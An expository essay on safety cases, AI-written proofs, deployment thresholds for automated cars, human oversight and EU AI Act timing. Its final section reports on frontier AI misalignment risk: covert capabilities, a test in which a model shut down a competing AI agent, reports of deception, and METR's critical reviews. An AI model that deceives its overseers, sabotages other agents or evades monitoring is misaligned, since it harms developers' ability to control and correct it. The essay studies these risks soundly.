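*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) tested the translation step on 285 claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro, a language model, turned each claim into a simple logical statement and then back into English. The result matched the original for 101 claims and kept the meaning for another 148, but changed or lost part of the meaning for 36, or about 13%. In one case, the model dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations". At that error rate, translating a safety case with 50 claims would alter the meaning of about six.

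Translating back into English also does not reveal some errors. If the model turns a claim that someone performed a threat assessment into a claim that the assessment was adequate, the English version will repeat the mistake, and a person will notice it only by comparing that version with the original.

Bloomfield also had two models look for defeaters in a report on an engineering project. They found many of the same risks and some different ones. They missed the one he considered most important, though they identified the general type of problem. He used the overlap between their lists to make a speculative estimate of the total number of defeaters, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. From one list of 40, he estimated a total of about 70. The true number could be higher, because models with similar training tend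 to find the same things.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA reviewed 14 works on using language models for safety cases. In one study, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the published examples in such studies were older than the models, so they might have been in the training data, and they were much simpler than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown the models to be effective for safety cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. A new test would still need unpublished safety cases of realistic size.

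They also object that automation may tempt people to skip the thinking, which is the hard part of writing a safety case. This objection applies however good the models are. Bloomfield similarly distinguishes the document from the understanding that engineers gain by writing it. An engineer who struggles to explain why drivers will take over may realise that nobody knows, but may not notice the gap if a model produces a fluent explanation. Bloomfield still found the models useful as a second opinion, which seems safer than having them write the first draft.

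### Software proofs written by AI

AI has sped up software proofs far more than other parts of a safety case. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work done with the verification company Theorem. The proofs show, for example, that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

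Claude began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote about 180 million lines of proof, covering 239 points where other software can call the libraries. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, then verified the proofs. Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, fixed them and proved the corrected code correct. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a modelled version of Linux.

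Google DeepMind has done similar work on the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Its AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled program and flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

People can rely on machine-checked proofs without reading millions of lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. No comparable checker exists for the text of a safety case, so a persuasive but wrong argument can get past a reviewer.

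A checker cannot verify that the model wrote the right specification, however. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of a model that had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement applies to nothing and is trivially provable. In a study they cite, the software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the remaining difficulties, but their example is easy to check.

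### Why the model of the driver is now the slow step

A proof about a supervised car can go wrong in the same way if its specification assumes that the driver always brakes within three seconds, when some drivers take ten. Engineers can check a model of software against the program itself, for example by running both on the same inputs. A driver has no source code, so engineers can only compare a model of the driver with what people do.

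Suppose proving the car's software correct takes a year and studying its drivers takes another six months. If AI cuts the proof to a week, the total falls from 18 months to just over six. Speeding up the proof further would save at most another week. A manufacturer could shorten the driver study by testing hundreds of people at once, but finding out how they behave after a year with the car still takes a year.

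AI can help with parts of this work, such as analysing recordings or building simulated drivers. Simulated drivers still need validation against real ones, especially in rare situations, where data is scarcest. Proofs that take less work to produce could also make the problem worse if developers use them to release updates more often, because each update may change how people behave.

Developers may concentrate on what they can now prove quickly. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, already criticise safety assurance for often focusing on technical measures such as overall performance, although these systems operate among people and organisations. More proofs about the car's software would not strengthen the weakest claim in its safety case, which is that the driver will take over in time.

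### Confirmation bias

Safety cases are written to show that a system is safe, and critics argue that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, rather than that it is safe.

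Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters throughout the project and to consider a countercase, which is a safety case for the opposite conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes personal bias in its standard list of possible defeaters, so authors have to consider whether it has affected their argument.

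These measures can still become a formality. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes scoring a case by how many of its listed defeaters the developer has resolved. A case that resolves ten out of ten trivial defeaters would score better than one that resolves nine out of ten serious ones, so a team that wants its product approved has a reason to list defeaters that are easy to resolve.

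A countercase is less likely to become a formality if a separate team writes it and has access to the same data. For the supervised car, that team could search recordings for drivers who passed the monitor's checks with brief glances, as the driver in San Antonio did. If it found none, that would be better evidence than the manufacturer's statement that it had considered the possibility.

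## How much must be shown before people rely on automation

Even with a good safety case, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. If they ask for too little, the automation hurts people, and if they ask for too much, people get hurt in accidents it would have prevented. Some researchers want near-certainty that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, and others would release it as soon as it is slightly better than people.

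### Strong assurance first

In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a US government panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The software would have to recognise targets whose characteristics nobody knew in advance, using computers that might be under attack. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and a battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Parnas argued that large programs become dependable mainly through use and repair, but the first real use of this one would be in a nuclear war.

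He also thought the shield could do harm without being used. The US could not safely give up its missiles for a defence it did not trust, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the defence might work, so both sides would build more weapons. Supporters replied that an imperfect shield could still be useful. That is true unless leaders take bigger risks because they feel protected.

Missile defence is an extreme case because a failure cannot be undone and there is no way to learn gradually from small failures. With automated driving, by contrast, a crash kills a few people and the manufacturer can switch the feature off the next day. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the UL 4600 standard, still wants strong assurance. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that causing fewer deaths than human drivers is not sufficient. The car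 must also avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people, and its developer should follow established safety standards.

Nobody can confirm a small improvement in the death rate before launch, which is one reason for relying on standards. At the 2013 US death rate, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would need to drive roughly 25 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. A fleet that was 75% safer would need only about 440 million miles, so the cars that just meet a lenient threshold are the hardest to check.

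Another reason for caution is that the longer people rely on automation, the harder it is to go back, because of the skill loss that Bainbridge described. A manufacturer can withdraw a feature in a day, but a hospital that has stopped training radiologists to read scans unaided cannot restore the old procedure that quickly.

### Deploying once automation is somewhat better

Waiting for strong assurance also has a downside, because people keep dying in crashes caused by human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared allowing automated cars onto the roads when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. Early release saved more lives in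 nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

The core of such a model is simple:

deaths per year = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here M is the number of miles driven, s is the share driven by automated cars, h is the death rate per mile for human drivers and a is the rate for automated cars. Early release helps because s starts growing sooner.

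A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the result depends on. Suppose 40,000 people would die each year if humans did all the driving. After launch, automated cars take over another 5% of the miles each year. In the basic case, they start 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily until they are 75% safer in year ten. The alternative is to wait ten years and launch cars that are already 75% safer.

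| What happens after an early launch | Lives saved in 20 years by launching now | Lives saved in 20 years by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The cars improve as expected | 293,600 | 82,500 |
| The cars are actually 10% worse than people at launch, but still reach 75% safer by year ten | 287,000 | 82,500 |
| The cars never get beyond 10% safer | 42,000 | 82,500 |
| A scandal leads to a ban after three years, and the cars return in year 16 | 25,500 | 82,500 |

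Most of the benefit in the basic case comes in the second decade, when the early policy has had ten more years of adoption. The starting level of safety hardly affects the result because there are few automated cars at first. The benefit depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to accept them. A company that can already sell a car that is 10% safer may have less reason to make it 75% safer, and one shocking crash could lead to a ban.

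The second row is a problem for this position. The arithmetic would support releasing cars that are worse than human drivers whenever the cars are expected to improve quickly, though Kalra and Groves did not propose this. Anyone who thinks releasing such cars would be wrong must believe that something besides the total number of deaths matters.

The formula also uses a single death rate for the automated car, with no separate term for a supervising driver, so it fits driverless taxis better than a car like the Ford in San Antonio. For driverless taxis, Waymo's record makes the choice between 10% and 75% less pressing than it was in 2017, at least for injuries. The choice still matters for deaths, for new cities and for companies that do not publish their mileage.

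### Letting reliance grow with the evidence

A developer can also start with a small fleet on easy roads and expand only as the safety record improves. This limits the damage if the system turns out to be worse than expected, and it produces evidence that laboratory testing cannot provide.

A regulator could limit how fast automation expands by allowing another stage only if it would cause no more than one death on average, even at the highest death rate consistent with the record. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile, so the next stage can be n/3 miles long. The total grows by a third with each stage. Starting from a million miles without a death, 20 more stages without one would bring the total to about 315 million miles. If there had been one death in n miles, the bound would be about 4.7/n, and the next stage could add only about a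 fifth to the total.

This rule doesn't help with the first million miles, when the developer has to rely on evidence from tracks, simulation and analysis. It also depends on each stage resembling the last, even though the software is updated and conditions get harder. It fails for a system like missile defence, because operating a small fleet in peacetime would show almost nothing about how the system would perform in a war.

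Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a similar case for AI. He argues that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, which is too long to wait. Companies should therefore adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. His main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. He says critics should focus less on the lack of rigour in these early commitments and more on whether companies keep revising them and resolve the open questions.

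A company can also weaken a commitment by revising it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Karnofsky's recommendations include flexibility, but a stage protects people only if the developer would stay at it when the evidence was bad, which is easier to believe when someone other than the developer makes that decision.

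### Weaker proof if a person can step in

Many developers and regulators accept less proof about the automation if a person can override it. The best argument for this is that tests cannot cover everything. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who criticise current practice, say that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, and that most organisations cannot afford to test long sequences. They conclude that someone has to assess the agent's actions while it runs.

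How much weaker the proof can be depends on how often the person catches a failure:

allowed automation failure rate = target rate of joint failures / P(operator misses it, given that the automation has failed)

If operators catch 90% of failures, the automation can fail ten times as often as it could alone, and the system will be just as safe. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it can fail only about 1.16 times as often, so it needs almost as much proof of safety as it would without operators.

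In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence the proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to then be able to review and approve the decision.

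Wilson and colleagues add that the law can give companies a reason to involve a person in name only. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so involving a person may avoid them. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

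Mitchell and colleagues object that overseeing an AI agent makes people worse at overseeing it. They add that this could also affect the agent, because developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. A tired reviewer may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may produce more such summaries, making the next reviewer's job even harder. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strong the effect is in any deployed agent.

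People learned when to trust search engines and may adapt to agents too, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ. A search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan, and agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They accept that better explanations might help, but tired people do not read them closely, and the explanations can be wrong. They also say that oversight may become unnecessary if developers make agents reliably do what people want, but nobody has yet shown that this can be done.

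One remedy they propose is planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This is the most useful of their remedies for deciding how much proof to require, because it measures the probability in the formula above, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. They also suggest separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approving the agent's work.

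### Where people disagree about facts, and where they do not

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Early release is more attractive if automation improves much faster in use than in testing. It is also safer if the developer can withdraw a bad system before people depend on it. A human fallback justifies weaker proof only if operators catch the automation's errors. These conditions vary between systems, so a person could consistently support early release for driverless taxis and strong assurance for missile defence.

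People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who may put whom at risk. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die on a city's roads each year, and that automation would change these numbers to 50 and 30. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Someone who counts only total deaths would approve. Koopman would object to making occupants safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. More driving data would make the numbers more precise but would not resolve this disagreement.

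Consent matters too. The driver in San Antonio chose to use BlueCruise, but the man he hit had not agreed to the risk. But people killed by drunk or distracted drivers have not consented either, and a regulator who delays a safer car leaves people exposed to that danger. Those who favour early release tend to treat deaths caused by automation and deaths caused by human drivers as equivalent. Those who want strong assurance often think a company has a special duty not to cause new deaths, even if releasing its system would prevent others.

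### What the rules demand

Aviation, driving and AI law combine these positions in different ways:

| Rule | What the automation must achieve | The human role |
|---|---|---|
| US certification of large passenger aircraft | A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one | Equipment must help pilots manage the errors they can be expected to make, as far as practicable |
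| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021 | The car must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts bringing itself to a stop |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | A person in the driving seat may have to take over on request |
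| Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | Article 14 sets no failure rate | People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it |

The aviation rule is the strictest, but it applies only to equipment. Official guidance has long considered it unfeasible to estimate pilots' error rates numerically, so manufacturers support their assumptions about pilots with judgement and simulator tests. With the 737 MAX, Boeing got one of these assumptions wrong and therefore rated the hazard as less severe than it was, so the strictest target did not apply.

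The UN regulation deals with the fallback driver more convincingly. Ten seconds will not be enough for everyone to take over, so the car has to stop safely if the driver does not respond. The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it. The US has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own cars and relied on recalls to fix defects, an approach closer to early release.

The UK threshold is higher than the one Kalra and Groves tested, because careful and competent drivers are safer than average. It is also harder to measure, as the Waymo comparisons showed. The British government planned to bring the full scheme into effect in 2027.

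Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to relying on human oversight. It identifies automation bias as a danger, and the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to competent, trained people. But the Act does not set the share of errors those people must catch. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about overreliance and a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time. Harmonised standards may eventually require a test of this.

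These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the first group of systems, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new start dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the technical standards are late.

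The late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities both contributed to the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

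Some systems may avoid Article 14 for much longer. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities are treated more strictly. An employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment system that never had to meet the oversight requirements. Article 14 never directly covered cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them under their own safety laws. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

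### Frontier AI

The most capable AI models, often called frontier models, are hard to fit into any of these schemes. There is no human accident rate to compare with the risk that a model will deliberately work against its developer. The worst outcomes may be impossible to undo, as with missile defence, but companies already use the models every day and learn from their mistakes, as with cars.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. The report makes separate claims for reversible and irreversible threats. Most of the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which give far weaker assurance than odds of one in a billion.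 Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test that contributed to the change, a model shut down a competing AI agent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could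 have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

An argument from limited capability can be sound. A car that cannot go faster than walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone, even if its brakes are poor. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it provides no evidence that their safeguards work. If METR is right, Anthropic will need a different argument for its future models, and it has not yet shown that it has one.

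METR's reviews of another risk, that AI will speed up its own development, follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion in February that this risk was very low, but not that the evidence in the report was adequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

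Amodei wants to slow development so that safety work can catch up. He argued in a September essay that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, developers can learn a great deal from them before building more capable ones, which weakens the argument that safety has to come from rapid deployment. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

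On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to stop each model from immediately helping to build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

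The 14-day wait is an experiment, and it is short compared with the time outside evaluation takes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. A study of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. A short wait can still slow the cycle a little and give staff time to notice obvious problems.

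Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows the rule. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. The exemption is reasonable, since delaying safety work would defeat the rule's purpose, but some research improves both safety and capability. An evaluator inside the company could check how Anthropic classifies such projects.

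Evaluators still depend on the company's permission. Anthropic has agreed to give six METR staff access similar to that of employees, but it redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of research speed, saying that competitors could use it. Amodei accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and he wants legislation that includes risk assessments and outside audits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports audits but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. Aviation has not fully solved this problem despite having had a regulator for decades, since the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing employees.
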